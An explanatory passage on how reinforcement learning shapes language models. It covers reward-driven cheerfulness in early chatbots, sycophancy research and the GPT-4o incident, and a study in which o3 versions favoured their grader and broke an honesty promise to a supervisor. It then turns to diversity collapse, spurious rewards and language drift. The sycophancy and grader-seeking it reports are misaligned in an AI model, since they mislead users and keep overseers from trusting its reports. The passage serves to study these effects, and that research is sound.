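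They also trained eight bots on one reward each. One reward, which the 2019 experiment had not used, was for positive sentiment in the bot's own words. The bot trained on this reward drew the most positive reactions of the eight (0.14) but received the lowest total rating (12.05). People can evidently respond warmly to a cheerful bot and still rate the conversation poorly. The bot rewarded for avoiding repetition had the highest total rating of the eight (15.48), which was still slightly below the pretrained model's, though within the margin of error.

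The two experiments gave different results for explicit feedback. Users could vote any reply up or down, but few did. In 2019, a bot trained on these votes had a total rating of 13.00, compared with 15.40 for one trained on users' sentiment. The researchers took this as evidence that votes were too rare to learn from. In 2020, with about three times as much data, the vote-trained bot's total was 14.53, compared with 14.40 for the sentiment-trained one. The earlier difference may have come from the small sample rather than from voting itself.

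Jaques said in a 2023 interview with the podcast Talk RL that the agent had become "overly positive, polite and cheerful". She also remembered it repeating a small set of behaviours that exploited the reward, and suspected that it had overfitted to a small amount of data. She described rewarding the bot for its own positive text, which fits the 2020 experiment better than the 2019 one. She wondered whether something similar happened when OpenAI trained a policy against a single reward model for too long.

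At the time, she and her co-authors treated the change of tone mainly as a success. In the 2020 paper, they suggested that developers may want a model to be positive and polite even if some users then think less of the conversation. That is a reasonable goal for a customer-service bot, for instance, but it also shows why they did not see the cheerfulness as a warning.

### From cheerfulness to sycophancy

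Sycophancy became a research subject of its own once people were asking language models for facts and advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found, for example, that the assistants often gave up correct answers when a user questioned those answers. They also found that, in the human comparisons used to train reward models, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one.

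The best-known case in a commercial product came two years later, with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the new replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its fuller account, says that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

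The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that such feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. But the update also made other changes, including to how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment separating the effects of these changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the buttons contributed.

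The chatbots of 2019 had received too few votes, but OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, and even a small proportion of them could supply plenty. Cobot had kept a separate policy for each person, which protected it against the preferences of its most eager trainers. ChatGPT lacked this protection because it had one default personality for everyone.

OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the model. In such trials, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to get more approval is likely to do well on measures of approval, so the trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none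 of its checks before release measured it. The chatbot researchers found the gap between people's reactions and the quality of the conversation because they had asked people to judge quality separately.

In both cases, a reward for users' positive reactions accompanied a shift towards warm, supportive language. The reactions looked encouraging even as the quality and variety of the chatbots' conversation declined, and as GPT-4o became less honest and potentially worse for users' wellbeing.

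The 2019 bot was cheerful, but that alone does not make it sycophantic. It made small talk, and "i'm glad to see you" is hardly a claim someone could check. Nobody tested it with questions to which the pleasing answer was false. The list of supportive phrases did include "you're right", "that's a good idea" and "you'll be fine", any of which can be sycophantic if untrue. But Jaques and colleagues reported one score for the whole list, which also contains harmless phrases such as "congrats", and did not check whether the bot was agreeing with mistakes.

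Their experiments therefore showed that rewarding people's reactions can make a model more ingratiating without making it better, but not that it would sacrifice the truth to please someone. Sharma and colleagues found evidence of that in models that could answer correctly but sometimes abandoned their correct answers. The GPT-4o incident repeats part of the early finding but differs from it in more than scale.

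### Models that side with their grader

The early chatbots did not need to know what a reward was. Training made cheerful wording more common because it had coincided with high rewards. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader rewards and act accordingly, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. The grader in the paper's experiments is a program that scores code, not a person, so the behavior it studies is related to sycophancy but not the same.

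They faced the same difficulty as with the sound business plan. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one. Putting a conflict in the prompt does not settle the matter, because a capable model may recognize the test and choose the answer it expects the testers to approve of. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed:

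1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of the preferences, and compared how often each copy used the style.

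If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − logit R(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f)

The logit of a rate p is log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps differences visible when p is close to 0 or 1. A positive Δ means that the model favors the grader. The method needs documents about more than one party, because a model that reads that graders like a certain style might conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early trials. They also tested the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

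They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. The coding tests involved trivial choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, but one further test involved honesty. The model had promised to be honest with a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and 9 percent of the time when those preferences were reversed. An early version broke it 40 percent and 24 percent of the time in the same two conditions. Δ therefore grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 between the early and late versions.

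Before it read any documents, the late version broke the promise close to 87 percent of the time. It did so less often once it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though it had read in the same documents that the leadership wanted the task done. So the model could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would score well. Part of the drop in broken promises may have come from reading about honesty at length, which could make any model more honest. But this would affect both copies, so it cannot easily explain the large difference between them.

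Someone who sees only the replies could easily mistake such a model for a sycophant. It would presumably agree with a user or correct them depending on which it expected the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions often followed the grader's preferences over users'. They limit their claims to coding and suggest that a model might rely on habits that satisfy users in ordinary chat but reason about graders when programming.

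RL may favour this strategy over simpler habits because working out what the grader wants can help in nearly all tasks, whereas a habit such as writing cheerful replies earns rewards only in some. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, such reasoning dominates by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. If variety and initial rarity are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where it dominates from those where it doesn't. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) predicts the same effect when total computation is fixed. If this is right, adding new kinds of tasks could discourage tricks that work in only one kind, such as asking a question in every turn, but encourage models to look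 for whatever the grader wants.

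## Loss of variety in what the model writes

Diversity collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few forms, matters more in some tasks than in others. It is harmless for a model to answer an arithmetic question correctly in the same words every time, but a user who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones. Narrowing also limits training, because a policy that no longer makes unusual attempts cannot learn from them.

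### Measuring variety

Researchers measure variety either in a model's probabilities or in the text it writes. They calculate entropy and peakiness from the probabilities. Peakiness is the share of probability on the most likely tokens, often the top one or top ten, and it usually rises as entropy falls.

Distinct-n measures variety in the text by dividing the number of different runs of n words by the total number of runs. If a chatbot replies "i do not know" twice and "i am not sure" once, six of the twelve words are different, so distinct-1 is 0.5. Six of the nine word pairs are different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. Long texts score lower because common words recur, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length. Distinct-n also counts two replies as varied if they say the same thing in different words, so some researchers use a second network to compare meanings.

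Measured variety depends on which texts the researchers pool. A good translation system may produce nearly the same sentence every time it translates a given input, but very different sentences for different inputs. A chatbot that opens every conversation with the same joke varies too little across conversations, even if its later replies differ. Studies of diversity therefore often report variety across samples for one prompt separately from variety across prompts.

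### Why rewards narrow a policy

Expected reward is the average Σ p(y) r(y), where p(y) is the probability of output y and r(y) is its reward. This average cannot exceed the highest reward, so a policy maximizes it by always producing the output with that reward. If one headline has a reward of 0.50 and an equally readable one has 0.49, the best policy never produces the second. The objective does not reward variety unless the designers add a term for it, such as a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

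In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), every correct answer usually earns the same reward, so a policy with one way of solving a problem scores no better than a policy with a hundred. Policies trained this way still often lose variety, partly because RL learns from samples and the policy samples likely outputs most often.

Sampling can narrow a policy even if the reward carries no information. Suppose a policy chooses between three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and every choice earns a reward of 1. Under the REINFORCE rule with a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, the chosen token's logit rises by one minus its probability, and every other token's logit falls by that token's probability.

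| Token chosen | Chance | Probabilities after the update | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.74, 0.18, 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.32, 0.59, 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.41, 0.28, 0.31 | 1.08 |

The expected change in each logit is zero. For the first token it is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0, and the other two sums also cancel. But expected entropy falls from about 0.90 to 0.81 nats, and the expected probability of the most likely token rises from 0.60 to about 0.66. The most likely token after the update is usually the same one as before, but it can be a different one, so the first token's own expected probability falls slightly, to 0.58.

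The effect shrinks quickly with the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, expected entropy falls by less than 0.001 nats per update, about a hundredth as much, but training takes many updates. Narrow distributions are also slow to widen again, because once one token has nearly all the probability, the program almost always picks it and its logit barely changes.

This matters for real rewards because BLEU is never negative. Without a baseline, REINFORCE makes every sampled translation with a positive score more likely, including the poor ones, and much of the reward acts like a constant. Subtracting the average reward removes this constant part.

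### A translation system with a constant reward

Choshen and colleagues wrote the main early study of this effect, which they examined in machine translation. They took distributions over 30,715 tokens from a pretrained translation network and gave every token a reward of 1. A single REINFORCE update reduced average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85.

In a longer simulation, one token stood for the correct translation and earned 2 points. The ten tokens that were most likely at the start earned 1, and all others earned nothing. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 updates, so the policy became almost deterministic. On average, the correct token became the most likely one only if it had started in second place, even though always choosing it would have maximized expected reward. A token that started below fourth place gained hardly any probability even after a million updates. The policy could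 therefore settle on a token that earned half the available reward.

Choshen and colleagues then trained a full German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. They repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, which contains no information about translation quality, and BLEU rose to 30.72.

The pretrained system already ranked the right word first in about two thirds of positions. In about a sixth of positions, the right word was not among its top three choices, and the simulations suggest that RL would rarely move it to first place from there. After RL training, the right word was in first place somewhat more often and in second place less often, with little consistent change further down. These results probably understate what RL can do, because the researchers counted only the reference translation's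 word as right, and most sentences have several good translations.

"On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation" concluded that RL was likely to help only where the pretrained system was already nearly correct. It argued that the reported gains in translation might come partly from effects unrelated to the reward, such as peakiness, in which probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely. Subtracting a baseline that made the expected reward zero stopped the system from learning anything. That is odd if the system was learning from differences in quality, since a baseline normally speeds up such learning.

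Greater peakiness can raise a score because the program then chooses its most likely words more often. Developers can get the same effect without training by lowering the temperature, the number the program divides every logit by. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5, for example, changes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

Caccia, Caccia and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, had already tested this on GANs (generative adversarial networks), text generators whose reward comes from a network that detects machine text. They found that lowering the temperature of an imitation-only model gave gains similar to those from GAN training. When they compared quality and variety together, the imitation-only models did better than the GANs. Earlier reports had often given only quality, which hid the loss of variety.

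### Translation rewards that did matter

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed the claim about rewards. They pointed out that the earlier experiments made little use of two standard tools, a baseline and control over how widely the policy explores. They also added a harder setting, in which a system pretrained on one collection of texts had to adapt to another.

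On familiar material, the best method raised the BLEU score only from 34.12 to 34.68. In the new domain, the pretrained system scored 20.35, and REINFORCE added up to 4.5 points. Minimum risk training, a related method that compares five translations of each sentence, added 6.7. A constant reward made the translations worse at the usual learning rate, but added 0.09 points on average at a tenth of that rate.

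Peakiness did not account for the improvements. In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any other method but brought no gain, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer concluded that "rewards do matter". Sampling at a higher temperature during training slowed the sharpening and moved more of the correct words out of the lowest ranks, so their low rank was not permanent.

The two papers agree more than this suggests. Both found gains of only about half a BLEU point from further training on familiar material. With so little to gain, a constant reward can look almost as good as a real one. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found larger gains where the system still had much to learn. The papers do conflict on whether a constant reward brings even the small gain. Their data, software and settings differ, so neither result fully explains the other.

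### Sameness within and across chatbots

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether RLHF makes large language models' writing less varied. They compared models trained with RLHF to models trained only to imitate human examples. The RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike their training data, but their summaries were much less varied. Variety fell most among samples for a single prompt. It also fell across prompts, though less, which suggests that the models wrote in a similar style whatever the input.

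The models compared came from the same pretrained model, so the loss of variety can be attributed to the training method. Developers might accept this loss because the models that wrote with less variety did better on unfamiliar inputs.

Two years later, Jiang, Chai and colleagues compared models from different developers in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests with no single right answer, and found that each model tended to repeat itself and that different models gave very similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers described time as a river or a weaver.

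This is weaker evidence about RL because the models had learned from much of the same internet text, and some developers also train on other models' output. Either could make models' writing similar even without RL. The study does show that switching to another company's chatbot may not restore much variety, which Kirk and colleagues' experiment could not have shown.

### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

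Similar narrowing appeared in RLVR, where it became known as entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes it as a substantial fall in entropy that concentrates most of the probability on a limited set of tokens. The paper also found that models with more severe collapse were more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy.

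Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, observed that most of the fall came early in training, after which accuracy stopped improving. They fitted accuracy R to entropy H with the formula

R = −a e^H + b

where a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. The policy gains accuracy by giving up entropy, and when entropy reaches zero, accuracy can go no higher than b − a. They also derived an approximation for how much one update changes entropy, up to a factor for the step size:

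ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(y | x), A(x, y))

Here π(y | x) is the policy's probability of writing y in response to x, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better y scored than usual. If likely outputs tend to score above average, as they normally do when a model is fairly good at a task, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If the best outputs are unlikely, entropy rises.

*Revisiting Entropy* traces most of the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. *UloRL* (2025) points more specifically to tokens in correct answers that the model already gave a high probability. When its experiments excluded these tokens from training, entropy rose instead of falling in all three models tested. The three-token example shows the same pattern. Reinforcing the most likely token cut entropy from 0.90 to 0.73 nats, reinforcing the second most likely hardly changed it, and reinforcing the least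 likely raised it.

Where a model loses variety matters as well as how much it loses. *R^3* (2026) reviews evidence that much of the variety in a model's reasoning comes from a small set of uncertain "forking tokens", where the model might begin one method of solving a problem or another. Becoming certain at these tokens removes whole lines of reasoning, whereas a model can be highly predictable in its grammar and arithmetic without losing methods.

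Simple remedies help only partly. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites findings that sampling at a higher temperature delays the collapse but does not prevent it. The paper also reports that putting more weight on uncertain tokens often fails, because this makes entropy change faster and makes it harder to control.

Researchers disagree on how much falling entropy should worry them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, treats entropy as the most important sign of stability. It describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successes reduces exploration, so the model finds fewer new successes and the old ones are reinforced further. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy improved as entropy fell in some cases and as it rose in others. It also describes a run in which falling entropy led to a worse policy. The effect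 depends on whether the model is concentrating on correct answers, which cannot be determined from entropy alone.

### Does RLVR only sharpen the pretrained model?

If RL mainly reinforces what a model already does, it may make good answers more frequent without making new ones possible. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, but when k is in the hundreds it measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

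Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem in 10 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent. After RL, it solves the first in 60 percent and never solves the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 6 to 30 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their pretrained versions when given a few attempts at each, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version. During one training run, accuracy on single attempts rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

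Over hundreds of attempts, a model has many chances to reach the right number through a wrong argument, and a model with more varied output would guess more widely. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics questions, the pretrained model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model, so guessing explains little on that set. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

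Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as then practised, made existing solutions easier to sample but did not create new kinds of reasoning. The trained models' solutions were already plausible outputs of the pretrained models. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

The finding applies to the public models and training methods of 2025, and Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training and tasks with many steps might remove the limit. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) reports that the share of problems solved in 64 attempts fell during training with a common algorithm, but rose with a version that set different limits on each update. That version also kept entropy much higher. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from the details of the algorithm, and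 RL does not have to reduce a model's range.

Sharpening also helps a user who asks a question once, because it raises the chance of a good answer. That user may not care that 256 attempts would have found another. The loss of variety matters more to someone who can check many candidates automatically or who wants to continue training.

### Random rewards that improved mathematics

In June 2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented an extreme form of the sharpening argument. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, then tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model had scored 49.4 percent on this set before training.

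| Reward for each response | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 if the answer is correct | 29.1 |
| 1 if it matches the model's most common earlier answer | 27.1 |
| 1 if it matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| 0 or 1 at random | 21.4 |
| 1 if the answer is in the required format | 13.8 |

A model cannot learn mathematics from a random reward, so the improvement must come from something it had learned earlier. In other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, spurious rewards mostly left performance roughly unchanged or made it worse, although correct rewards improved several of these models.

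Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to one habit. Before training, 65 percent of the Qwen model's answers contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without it. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6 percent. This too is a loss of variety, because most of the solutions in ordinary language disappeared.

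If every answer had been as accurate as those with code, the total score would have risen by about 11.5 points, roughly half the gain from random rewards. This estimate is rough because the model may have used code on easier problems, but a direct test supports it. When the researchers made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models, for which using code was not helpful.

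The use of code does not fully explain these results. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the reward for correct formatting stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers still helped on MATH-500. They suggested that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones and came from mostly sound reasoning.

### Rival explanations for the gains

Shao and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples several responses to each question and compares their rewards. The advantage of response i is

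A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Under random rewards, good and bad responses have the same expected advantage, which is zero. The model might therefore be expected to wander aimlessly.

Shao and colleagues favour clipping as the explanation. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token further once its probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20 percent. With a 20 percent limit, a token with a probability of 0.6 can rise to 0.72, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A token at 0.9 never reaches its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping can therefore favour habits that are already common. With clipping switched off, random rewards no longer reliably increased the use of code or improved accuracy, though individual runs varied greatly. The first version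 of the paper left the exact mechanism open, and they made clipping the main explanation in a February 2026 revision.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the opposite result. In their runs on the same model, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The conflicting runs are stronger evidence against clipping as the explanation than this calculation, which compares typical sizes. Under random rewards, the ordinary part points in different directions and averages out, so a much smaller bias in a constant direction could still add up.

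Chen and colleagues found that clipping lowers entropy. Without clipping, entropy rose under random rewards. This is consistent with the three-token example, where entropy fell, because that example starts from a fairly even distribution. For a choice between two tokens, their theory predicts that random updates lower expected entropy only if the more likely token's probability is below about 0.82. Above that threshold, they tend to spread the probability more evenly.

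They offer the model's strength as an explanation instead. If most of a model's responses are correct, few wrong ones can receive a reward by accident. Consistent with this, a strong Llama model that had learned from a reasoning model's solutions improved from 65.6 to 76.6 percent in 100 steps without clipping, before training became unstable and its accuracy fell sharply. A smaller Qwen model did not achieve similar gains. Their formula for the expected damage from random rewards is

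n(G − n) / G

where n is the number of correct responses in a group of G. With 16 responses, the damage is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But it is also 1.75 if only two are correct, and in every case it equals the whole of the useful signal that correct rewards would have supplied. The formula helps explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

A third explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a problem from its first 60 percent for 54.6 percent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, created new calculation problems that no model could have memorized. Only accurate rewards led to steady improvement on these problems beyond what the pretrained model could do. The gains in *Spurious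 Rewards* also largely disappeared on a 2025 competition held after the models' training data ended.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. After training on spurious rewards, the model predicted the answers to contaminated problems better but the problem text worse. The researchers copied internal activity from the trained model into the original and located a group of middle layers that seemed to trigger recall of stored answers. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons there raised or lowered scores on contaminated problems. They found no similar mechanism in a Llama model.

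Memorization explains much about MATH-500, but random rewards can also help on problems that the model has not seen. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used synthetic arithmetic and checkpoints from different points in an OLMo model's pretraining. They trained two checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards, 16 times for each of two sets of responses. The earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points with one set and 2.9 with the other. The later one, which had also seen a small amount of more specialized data, gained 4.5 and 13.7. Since both checkpoints were trained on the same responses, the quality of the responses cannot explain the difference.

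The prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. One run's score on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When they removed the instruction as well, no run got above 23 percent. They concluded that random training can bring out an ability that a model has but rarely uses, if the prompt points towards it.

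The 68.5 percent figure comes from the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run requires the correct answers. Random rewards made training results more variable, which raises the maximum even if the average barely changes. The average gains are a better measure of the effect of random rewards alone, and most were modest.

Some of the original gain may also reflect a poor starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the researchers who ran the random-reward experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers on these grounds, arguing that RL should at least outperform a standard prompt, which requires no training.

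These explanations can all be partly right. Memorization and an unfavourable prompt could account for much of the gain on MATH-500, and code and other useful habits for some of the rest. The least settled question is how random updates move a model towards such habits more often than away from them. Clipping would explain this, but the two groups that switched it off got conflicting results.

### The translation dispute and the random-reward dispute

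Shao and colleagues cite Choshen and colleagues among earlier evidence that RL brings out what a pretrained model can already do. Both groups replaced an informative reward with an uninformative one, got much of the same improvement, and traced it to outputs that the model already favoured. Others later found that both results depended on the model and the data. Both improvements could also be obtained more simply, by lowering the temperature for translation and changing the prompt for mathematics.

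The mechanisms differ, however. Choshen and colleagues used a constant reward without a baseline, so every sampled token became more likely. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant reward produces no update, and Shao and colleagues saw no change when every response earned zero. A random reward does produce updates, but half of them make the sampled response less likely. The calculation with three tokens therefore explains the translation result much better than the result on mathematics.

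The two models also narrowed in different ways. The translation system became more certain of individual words, while the Qwen model shifted towards a particular method of solving problems. The later effect does not require greater certainty about words, since Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve under random rewards while entropy rose.

Even a large gain on a benchmark does not prove that a model learned from its reward. In translation, the constant reward matched the real one partly because the real one added only 0.42 BLEU points. In mathematics, however, correct rewards produced a large improvement, and random rewards produced about three quarters as much. Shao and colleagues recommend including random rewards as a control and testing more than one family of models.

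## Drift away from human language

In language drift, a model's language moves away from human language, even while its task score rises. This differs from a loss of variety, after which a model can still write good English. Researchers first described drift in pairs of agents that trained by talking to each other. In the 2020s, it appeared in the chains of thought of reasoning models.

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguished three kinds of drift using a game played by two neural networks, a speaker and a listener. Both see two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker is told which one is the target. The speaker describes the target, the listener picks a scene, and both earn a reward if the pick is right.

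- Structural drift affects grammar and fluency. One speaker wrote "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word.
- Semantic drift changes what words mean. Another speaker used "tree" to refer to the ground.
- Pragmatic drift creates conventions that only the trained pair shares. A speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the listener picked the right one. The two networks had trained together, and the sentence had come to mean something more, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target picture was darker.

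Strange text can also come from reward exploitation. If the reward comes from a program that rates how positive a text is, a model can learn to repeat a single token that gets a high rating. The program overrates the text itself, as ROUGE did with the summarizer's fragments. In language drift, the reward depends on whether the text gets a task done, and nothing in the reward requires the text to be normal. Sullivan and Koller (2026) make the same distinction in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* and study only language that is new but internally coherent.

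They also doubt that switching between languages always counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too. If a model starts a sentence in English, finishes it in Chinese, and uses every word correctly, a reader who knows both languages can still follow it.

### Negotiating agents that left English

The first well-known case came from Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, which always totaled 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

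The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so the researchers trained them further with REINFORCE, using the points an agent won as its reward. When this training updated both agents, their language diverged from human language. A message only had to work on a partner that was also changing, so the pair could settle on any code.

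After imitation training, Lewis and colleagues froze one agent and trained only the other, which then had to use language that a model trained to imitate people would understand. They also did one imitation update on the human conversations after every four RL updates.

With these changes, the RL agent beat the imitation agent by 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people, it scored 4.3 to their 5.0 and reached a deal in 67 percent of conversations, compared with 77 percent for the imitation agent. The best negotiator also simulated possible continuations of the conversation before each turn. It outscored people by 4.6 to 4.2, but many people preferred no deal to the one it demanded, and it reached agreement in only 57 percent of conversations.

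The agents could all converse with people, but some of their habits worked better with the frozen partner. The best negotiator often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such words usually came near the end of the human conversations, so the model predicted that its partner would accept whatever followed. This resembles pragmatic drift, even though only one agent was learning. Freezing the partner prevents the two agents from developing a new shared code, but the learner can still learn phrases that affect the partner differently from a person.

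### How the press told the story

In July 2017, the magazine *Fast Co. Design* published the most famous exchange from this research. One agent wrote "I can can I I everything else" and the other answered "Balls have zero to me to me", repeating the last two words many times. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the agents had "no reward to sticking to English", and that an agent might say a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. That is a plausible reading of the repetition, but the paper neither includes nor analyses the exchange, so it is only an illustration.

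As more outlets picked up the story, they presented a routine change to an experiment as an emergency. The *Telegraph* announced in a headline that Facebook had shut down its robots after they invented their own language. An Australian television channel called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017).

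Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was continuing. The team had wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which the bots did not use English normally and added known techniques to correct this. Lewis called the drift "not important or particularly surprising" and said there was nothing inherently dangerous in letting AI systems develop their own languages, because they still pursue the goals people give them. The headlines were wrong about the shutdown, but Lewis did not mention that people cannot easily check messages in a language they don't understand.

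The story returned in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to ask for private channels. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) notes that these agents were already trained models that did not learn from their conversations. Their posts more likely imitated science fiction and human forum messages. Batra suspected that their training data also included news coverage of the 2017 experiment.

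### A translation game that measured drift

It is hard to tell what a negotiating agent meant by a strange sentence. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a translation game in which the intended meaning is known. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second agent learns to translate that English into the correct German sentence. The first agent trains with REINFORCE, and its reward is the log-probability that the second agent assigns to the correct German sentence. The reward does not depend on the quality of the English.

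Both agents first learned from translated talks, then played the game with photograph captions. Every caption had human translations in all three languages, so the researchers could track both the final German and the intermediate English. They capped the length of the English messages because the first agent otherwise repeated tokens endlessly.

They also tried two additions to the first agent's reward. One was the log-probability of the English message under a separate language model, which favours fluent sentences. The other came from a network that matches captions with photographs, and it was higher if the message fitted the photograph. These are the BLEU scores with a language model trained on Wikipedia articles:

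| Training | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, no addition | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, photograph reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both learn, language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, both rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

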